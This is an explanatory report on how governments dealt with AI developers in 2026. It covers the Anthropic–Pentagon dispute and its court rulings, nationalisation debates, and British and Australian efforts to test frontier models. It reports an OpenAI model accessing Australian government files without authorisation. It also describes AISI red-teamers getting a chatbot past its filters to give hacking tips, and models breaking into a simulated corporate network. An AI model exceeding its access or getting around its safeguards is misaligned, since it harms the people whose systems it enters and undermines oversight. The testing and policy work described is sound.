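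Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and some senators are preparing a broad AI bill. The bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, with a federal law as "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

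### Would such a law favour large companies?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. In October 2025 he called its approach a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). In August 2026 he compared federal testing to a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that new models would wait in line while China moved ahead.

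Amodei denies that the rules would burden small companies, writing in the November essay that the regulation Anthropic has supported applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". But Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that legislation circulated by Anthropic would define a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ calculations, when today's leading models use about 10²⁷. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

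A training run at the proposed threshold would cost about $14 million if chips rent for $2 an hour, since the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for about 29 days uses roughly 7 million chip-hours. A student or a very small company wouldn't spend that much, but a well-funded start-up could, so it might be affected even if its model was far behind the leading ones.

Sacks therefore has a good argument against the threshold, whatever Anthropic's motives are. Congress could set it higher and update it regularly, or give smaller developers a cheap preliminary test and require the full review only if the results were worrying.

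His worry about queues is also reasonable, because a developer could lose its whole lead during a delay of several months. But delays happened in 2026 even without a testing law. Sacks himself publicly explained the government's case for the June order, which cut off users' access to two models for weeks. A law could give officials a fixed period to object and let the developer go ahead if they missed the deadline.

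## Could a government compel a developer to serve it, or take it over?

Export controls restrict who can use a model, but a government may also want to use a model itself and find that the developer rejects its terms. This happened to the Pentagon in early 2026, several months before the June directive. In that case, a government can bargain as a customer, exclude the company from government work, order it to supply the model, buy a stake in it, or take it over completely.

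### Bargaining as a customer

A government needs no special legal power to bargain with a developer. It can write its requirements into a contract and buy elsewhere if the developer refuses, but it gets only what the developer agrees to sell.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which recounts the dispute. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its usual rules and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting a weapon kill without a person approving the attack.

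In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law was written before AI had its current abilities. For example, an agency can lawfully buy millions of location records. It could never have employed enough people to read them all, but a model could build a profile of everyone in them.

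Neither side changed its position. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (the administration calls him the Secretary of War), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

### Shutting a company out

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

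Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, which supplies the military and resells Claude, to choose between the military and Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

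The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on a 2010 law that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

Exclusion put far more pressure on Anthropic than losing a contract would have. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the $200 million at stake in the agreement. Exclusion punishes the supplier and warns others, but it doesn't give the government a model, and the government loses the use of the product. According to news reports that the court cites, the NSA had started using Mythos anyway by April.

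### Why did two courts reach different results?

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. In addition, the 2010 law covers only the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and it did not let Hegseth ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

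Lin thought the government's behaviour undermined its case, because officials who feared sabotage would hardly have threatened to make Anthropic an essential supplier or emailed about a deal the next day. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that the two threats were consistent, since one would have removed the restrictions and the other the software, but that doesn't explain the ban on unrelated business.

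In April the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which was considering the 2018 law, declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

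On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating its design, whatever Anthropic's motive. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. It found that the Pentagon had given the company enough process by notifying it promptly and letting it contest the decision.

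Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). She thought Congress was worried about foreign sabotage, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described different threats.

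The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Both courts also accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own suppliers. But they disagreed about why it acted and emphasised different facts about the technology.

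Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and can't see how the Pentagon uses it. The limits on surveillance and weapons therefore existed only in the contract. The appeals court looked at what Anthropic could do before delivery, such as train the next model to refuse. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, so it would probably notice if Claude refused a common task, but it might miss a refusal that appeared only in an unusual situation. That possibility is the better argument for the majority's concern. But every developer trains its models to refuse some things, so the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI or Google if either had a dispute with the Pentagon.

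Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In the California case, the Justice Department had already narrowed Hegseth's announcement. It said defence contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

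On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

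### May a supplier limit lawful military use?

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the law decide what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own rules. After the September ruling, Michael wrote that soldiers would sleep better knowing that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a narrower argument about reliability: a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty during operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. If four suppliers each had their own list of banned uses, an officer planning an operation would have to check which uses each supplier allowed. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

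Anthropic replied that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. It claimed only the right to say what its product was fit for and to refuse to sell it for other uses. It could also point out that "lawful" often means what the government's lawyers say is lawful, sometimes in secret. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that developers will be reluctant to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

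The Pentagon has a strong case against hidden or unpredictable limits, because an officer needs to know beforehand what the software will do. Its case is much weaker against limits that a company states before the sale. An aircraft maker that says its plane can't safely carry a certain bomb isn't making the air force's decisions, and the air force can buy a different plane. In February 2026 the Pentagon had other suppliers, as Hegseth pointed out. The argument for allowing stated limits would be harder to make if every leading developer refused the same use, because a few executives would then have decided a public question without a vote.

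In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin also declined to choose between the two positions, calling that a public policy question that was not for the court to answer.

### Ordering a company to supply

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the President require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. In March 2020, for example, Trump used it to make General Motors produce ventilators.

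The Defense Production Act would probably help the government most in getting priority. If Anthropic were short of computing power, the government could demand to be served before commercial customers. It would be harder to use the Act to remove Anthropic's restrictions on how its models are used. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its ban on use in autonomous weapons was one of those terms. The government could reply that it was ordering a model Anthropic already supplies, and that Congress didn't mean to let a supplier escape the Act by writing a restrictive contract.

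That reply only works for a model that Anthropic has already made. If Claude refused to pick targets because of its training, the government would be asking Anthropic to make a different product. Anthropic could also argue that forcing it to retrain a model to say things the company objects to violates its freedom of speech.

A person who wilfully disobeys an order under this part of the Act faces up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but the prison term might matter to its executives. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

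Even a successful order can't make engineers stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, so they could resign, and those who stayed could choose to do no more than the order required. This would matter more for a frontier model than for the ventilators that General Motors could build from a finished design, because a model needs constant work to fix faults and its successor depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

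The evidence on how many staff would leave is mixed. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and he returned within five days. But Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and many stood to lose money if the company collapsed. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Only about a dozen reportedly resigned, but Google let the contract expire. In 2026, 38 employees of OpenAI, Google and other AI companies backed Anthropic in Lin's court, so an engineer who left one developer over military work would find sympathetic colleagues at others. Most engineers would probably not leave over a single order, but a developer could lose much of its lead if a few dozen of its best engineers did.

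### Owning a share

In 2026 several people proposed that the government own part of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a 50% public stake. OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5% stake for the government, and Trump said he "might" take stakes in AI companies.

At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, the amounts would be:

5% × $965 billion ≈ $48 billion

50% × $965 billion ≈ $483 billion

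A company can sell or give shares to the government. If the government takes them, the Constitution requires "just compensation", which normally means the market price. Congress could try to avoid paying by requiring companies to pay a tax in newly issued shares, and the courts would then have to decide whether that was really a tax.

No general law authorises such purchases, but in August 2025 the Trump administration converted grants that Congress had provided for chip factories into a stake of about 10% in the American chipmaker Intel. It took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving the company's sale to a Japanese buyer. That share lets the government veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters, without making it a large investor.

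Owning a stake in a developer is therefore different from holding a veto over its decisions. A 5% stake in OpenAI would give the public some of the profits, which could matter a great deal if AI takes over work that people are now paid to do. It wouldn't let the Pentagon choose how the military uses a model. Even a 50% stake might not be enough, because the other owners could vote together to block the government. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the right to appoint a majority of the directors, so shareholders don't choose most of the board.

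Ownership would also give officials a reason to regulate badly. With a $483 billion stake in Anthropic, the government would lose money whenever it delayed one of the company's models and make money by slowing down a rival.

### What did the Supreme Court forbid in 1952?

President Truman tried something close to nationalisation during the Korean War. On 8 April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman said a strike would endanger the troops. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf, much as the telephone companies' managers had in 1918. Congress had authorised the 1918 takeover but not Truman's.

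The steel companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. A President's order needs authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and Truman's had neither. Being commander-in-chief didn't entitle him to seize factories at home. Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman hadn't met them, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize companies in labour disputes. He returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for seven weeks.

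Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide for later cases. He thought a President's power was strongest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when Congress had opposed it.

A President who seized Anthropic on his own authority would very likely lose in court, so his lawyers would look for a statute. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. A law from 1948 still lets the President take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. However, it covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic programme, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that millions of people use.

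*Youngstown* offers much less protection against milder measures. Anthropic relied on it to challenge Trump's order that agencies stop using Claude, but this was the one claim Lin rejected entirely, because the company hadn't shown that the order clearly exceeded the President's authority. A President deciding what his own agencies use is in a stronger position than one who seizes private property. *Youngstown* also doesn't stop Congress from nationalising a developer, as long as it pays compensation.

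Courts can also rule too late to protect a developer. The government held the mills for about eight weeks, and the companies got back roughly what they had lost. If officials controlled an AI developer for that long, they could copy the weights and learn the training methods, and no court could undo that.

### Should there be a single government project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build superhuman AI. He thought it implausible that the government would leave such a powerful technology to start-ups. In his view, private companies couldn't protect the weights from Chinese spies, and a weapon this important would need a proper chain of command. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily and work for the government as Boeing and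 Lockheed Martin do, but he didn't expect literal nationalisation. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

It is too early to say whether he was wrong about the date. By November 2026 the government was testing models and had shown that it could halt one. But the leading developers remained separate private companies, and the September accord left much of the policing to them.

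Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis described something closer to this in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They expected the government to gain control gradually, through security requirements, oversight and limits on deployment, because it could get most of what it wanted without the drawbacks of a takeover. Partial control also helps companies keep their staff and investors, and preserves some competition. Its weakness, which Hoefer also saw in export letters, is that it can build up without Congress ever voting on it.

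Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, asked in 2024 whether there should be just one Western project, and tentatively concluded that there shouldn't. They considered three effects:

- **Racing.** A single project wouldn't need to hurry to beat other Western developers, so it could spend longer on safety. But a large American government project might alarm China and speed up that race.
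- **Security.** One project would have fewer sites to guard and more help from the government. It would also be a more attractive target, and the government could help several companies improve their security without merging them.
- **Power.** One project would have no competitors to limit what its leaders could do or charge. Hadshar and Davidson thought this effect clearly counted against merging, while the other two could go either way.

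They also pointed out that a merger is hard to undo. Separate companies can still combine later, but once they share staff and secrets, a government that controls the combined company may not want to break it up. This is a good reason to wait, unless waiting makes theft much more likely. If the companies couldn't protect their weights even with government help, Aschenbrenner would have the stronger case.

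### Would a takeover remove a check on the government?

Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders. A president who wanted to spy on every political opponent would need thousands of analysts, some of whom would refuse or talk to a journalist. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. The danger is greatest when a few people control the most capable systems and nobody else has anything comparable.

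Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance was a small example of an outside check on the government. It had limited force because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, but it put the question before the public and two federal courts. If the government had owned Anthropic, the disagreement would have stayed internal, and Hegseth could have dismissed whoever raised it.

The usual reply is that private companies are even less accountable. Voters can't remove Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as they can a president, and he can change the company's rules whenever he and the board agree. The heads of AI companies might also misuse their models, which *AI-Enabled Coups* treats as a danger too. This is a good argument for regulating developers. It supports a takeover only if elections and courts would control the combined power of the government and the developer better than they control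 each separately, and they might do worse. A government with its own frontier model would be better at watching its critics, and judges would depend on officials to explain what the model was doing.

Congress could make AI developers more accountable without adding their power to the government's. It could ban the mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to support, and require a human decision before a weapon kills. Soldiers and officials would then follow rules set by elected representatives, which is what the Pentagon says it wants. Unlike Anthropic's contract, these rules would also cover models from OpenAI and Google.

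## How have allied governments responded to losing access?

In June 2026, allied governments, like everyone else, lost the use of the American frontier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In September, Britain also found that it could no longer count on testing new American models before their release, which hardly any other ally could do at all. Britain lobbied and got at least some access back, and Britain and Australia proposed new rules. Much of the money for independent AI dates from before the June cut-off. These documented steps are more modest than the move away from American suppliers that critics such as Kerry expected the cut-off to cause.

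### Testing by invitation

Britain founded AISI in November 2023. By 2026 it had roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express. CAISI, its American counterpart, was due to receive about $10 million that year. The funding figures may cover different periods, but AISI is clearly the larger body.

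Before a launch, AISI's testers measure what a model can do and look for ways past its filters. They report what they find to the developer, which tries to fix the problems. One team needed about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips.

No law requires developers to take part in AISI's testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill got Britain a lot of access at first. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. In August, AI minister Kanishka Narayan claimed that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

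Permission to test Mythos and Fable didn't stop British customers from losing both in June. Four days after the directive, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with the two models before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

The minister also pointed to £1.6 billion for sovereign AI, made up of £500 million to invest in British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. Both schemes predate the cut-off. The government launched the investment fund on 16 April, according to Computer Weekly's *Science, Innovation and Technology committee chair questions UK’s tech sovereignty approach*, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced the hardware plan on 28 April. Her department's reasoning, set out in DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, is that five companies control 70%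 of the world's AI computing power, so Britain should become indispensable in a few technologies and give others a reason not to cut it off.

The clearest British reaction to the June events came from Parliament, where a committee of MPs cited the American restrictions in July and asked the government for a strategy on sovereign AI. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that Britain could have its access cut off "at the whim of its partners" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*). The government does not have to follow the committee's recommendations.

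### The model AISI didn't get

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that it was working with the US government to add others in the US and abroad.

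On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, about the missing model. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it might also help keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

MPs also had trouble getting answers from AISI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to its director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

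De Zoete wrote to Byrne about the missing model later that month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes another line, in which he defends AISI's ability to test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

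That was a fair answer to anyone who thought AISI had lost all access, but it was a narrower claim than Narayan's in August. If AISI doesn't get access to a model with a new ability, its testers have to wait for a competitor to develop a model with the same ability.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

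AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that, because American agencies could have examined the model first and AISI second, both before the launch. It is less clear whether the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic launched that model more than three weeks before Politico's report, and nobody has published the date of the request.

Sources also differ on how forceful the White House was. Business Standard's reprint of a Bloomberg article, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, uses "tells" in its headline and "requested" in its text. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing. "Asked" is better supported, because it comes from Politico's original reporting and none of these accounts cites a legal order, although even a request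 carried an implied threat after the June directive.

### What does a government gain by testing someone else's model?

A government that tests a model early can warn people about it without relying on the developer's claims. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. Two days later, ministers used the results in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned that AI could now find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them.

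Early testing also gives organisations time to strengthen their systems, if the results are specific enough to act on. For example, AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with SpecterOps, an American security company. The network had defences that many real companies use, such as a separate computer for administrators and software that blocks suspicious programs. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, this one had no planted attack path. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain control of the research department's Windows machines.

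Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test was easier than a real attack because no human defenders were watching, one of Windows' main protections was off, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services sooner than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The NCSC still told British organisations to revisit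 their risk assessments. The organisations could do so because OpenAI had let AISI test the models with safeguards off.

Britain also uses AISI in its diplomacy. After the Mythos tests, Kendall told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, and she named France, Germany and Canada as "middle powers" that Britain would work with (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). The week Politico's story appeared, Burnham was at the United Nations promoting AISI as a reason for Britain to lead on AI safety, an argument that is much weaker if AISI can't get the newest models.

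Other allies probably lost a source of information too. When AISI published its Mythos results, governments such as Canada's or Germany's could read an assessment that came from neither Anthropic nor the US government. They couldn't do that for Mythos 5.1.

The White House could reply that American agencies are responsible for American systems, and that a few weeks' delay does Britain little harm while almost nobody else has the model. That's reasonable if the delay is short. But while AISI waits, the United States goes without the help of a testing agency bigger than its own.

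### How did Britain get access back?

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied for it. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

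The White House's reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model doesn't show that either company had started sharing again. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, so they could more easily avoid saying exactly what it had regained. The December results show that OpenAI, at least, was cooperating by then, but not when AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra.

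Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. None of these accounts mentions anything that Britain gave in return. Britain had no frontier model of its own in 2026, whereas it already had its own bomb when it regained American nuclear help in 1958. It did have testers whose work was useful to both the developers and the US government, which may be why persuasion was enough. Another possible explanation is that American agencies had finished their own reviews.

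Narayan spoke 41 days after Mythos 5.1 launched. A leading model typically stays ahead for about seven weeks, which is when early testing is most valuable, so most of that period had already passed. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 four weeks later, so even if AISI received Mythos 5.1 in October, it had little time to study the model before a newer one replaced it.

When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

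### Britain's plans after October

In his speech on 12 October, Narayan also announced a task force to protect government systems. In two trials, frontier AI had already found more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in those systems. He said the government would consider strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

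On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British law and concludes that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee early access.

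If a British access law required Anthropic to share a model that the US government had forbidden it to share with foreigners, Anthropic would probably obey the US government, which can imprison its executives, and keep the model out of Britain.

Burnham has put more of his effort into an international agreement. In September he told business leaders that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". On 30 November Burnham raised the idea again before a committee of senior MPs, citing a new letter in which AISI warned him that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute said it was highly uncertain about this (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

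He proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
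- AI serves the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and promised that it would publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The compact is still a proposal, and it deals with safety more than access. The guardrail on independent checks might help AISI, depending on who counts as an expert and who chooses them. But a government could accept all four guardrails and still keep its companies' best models from allies. It could even cite the need to keep AI away from bad actors as its reason. The United States belongs to the G20, which works by consensus, so Trump could block anything binding. The leaders' summit isn't until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world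 couldn't wait that long.

### Australia reacts to a break-in

Australia has gone further than Britain towards binding rules, but mainly for a different reason. In September its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without authorisation. OpenAI had taken months to identify the problem and tell the government, and it later apologised.

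On 12 October the leaders of a parliamentary committee on AI, one from each main party, wrote to Albanese with early recommendations. One was to require companies training frontier models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, early access to new models (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*).

The Australian government announced on 10 November that it would introduce mandatory standards for frontier AI companies operating in the country. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and a new regulator would enforce the standards. The committee's final report followed with 46 recommendations, including giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that none of this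 changes the law yet.

The condition on training resembles what European governments did with Marconi's radio stations, since it applies to something on Australian soil. It gives Australia no bargaining power over companies that train their models elsewhere, as the leading developers mostly do. For those companies, the committee suggests relying on the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend partly on AISI and CAISI, and on which models the US government let those institutes test and discuss.

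### The European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India

The evidence cited here on these five is much thinner than on Britain and Australia, and it includes no budget, procurement change or access deal that any of them adopted because of the limited Mythos release or the June cut-off. They may still have acted, so it would be wrong to rank them on this evidence.

All five had started spending on their own AI, or regulating other people's, before 2026:

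| Government | Earlier commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion of public and private money | February 2025 |
| Canada | Up to C$2 billion for AI computing | April 2024 |
| Japan | A national AI safety institute | February 2024 |
| South Korea | Five teams chosen to develop Korean models | August 2025 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, about ₹10,400 crore (roughly $1.25 billion) | March 2024 |

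Kerry's count of sovereign AI projects probably includes many schemes like these, none of which can be a response to the cut-off.

Unlike Britain, the EU has a law, the AI Act of 2024, that allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. But the Act covers models that companies offer in the EU, so it would do little about one that Anthropic gave only to American organisations.

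Several of these governments have taken part in talks on AI safety. Japan leads a G7 project on the subject, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. In October the Guardian reported talks on international safety standards involving France, Germany, Finland, Ireland, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, among others (UA.News' *Britain to strengthen cyber defences and urge AI companies to improve safety*). These talks could matter later, but they hadn't given any participant a model to test or use.

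### Did restored access reduce the effort?

Britain is the only ally here that lost a specific form of access, negotiated, and reported getting it back, so it offers the only direct evidence of how a government acts after that. Its ministers kept up their efforts. In the seven weeks after Narayan's speech, they announced the £500 million and the proposed compact, and Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

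Cyberattacks were probably a bigger reason for that activity than AISI's lack of access to some models. In late November an attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Britain's new money is for testing and defence, which help it cope with other countries' models, and doesn't fund a British model to replace them. Narayan called for more home-grown technology in October, but the large commitments to it date from the spring. The government also plans to use frontier AI to defend its own departments, so it may rely more on American developers than before.

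The restoration of access may have hurt the case for a law on model access most of all. In August Narayan had said that ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. Within weeks those arrangements failed to get AISI a model. If they had kept failing, ministers would have found it hard to avoid legislating. But lobbying restored access, and by early December the demand for statutory access was still coming from MPs, not the government.

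## What can a country do about depending on a US developer?

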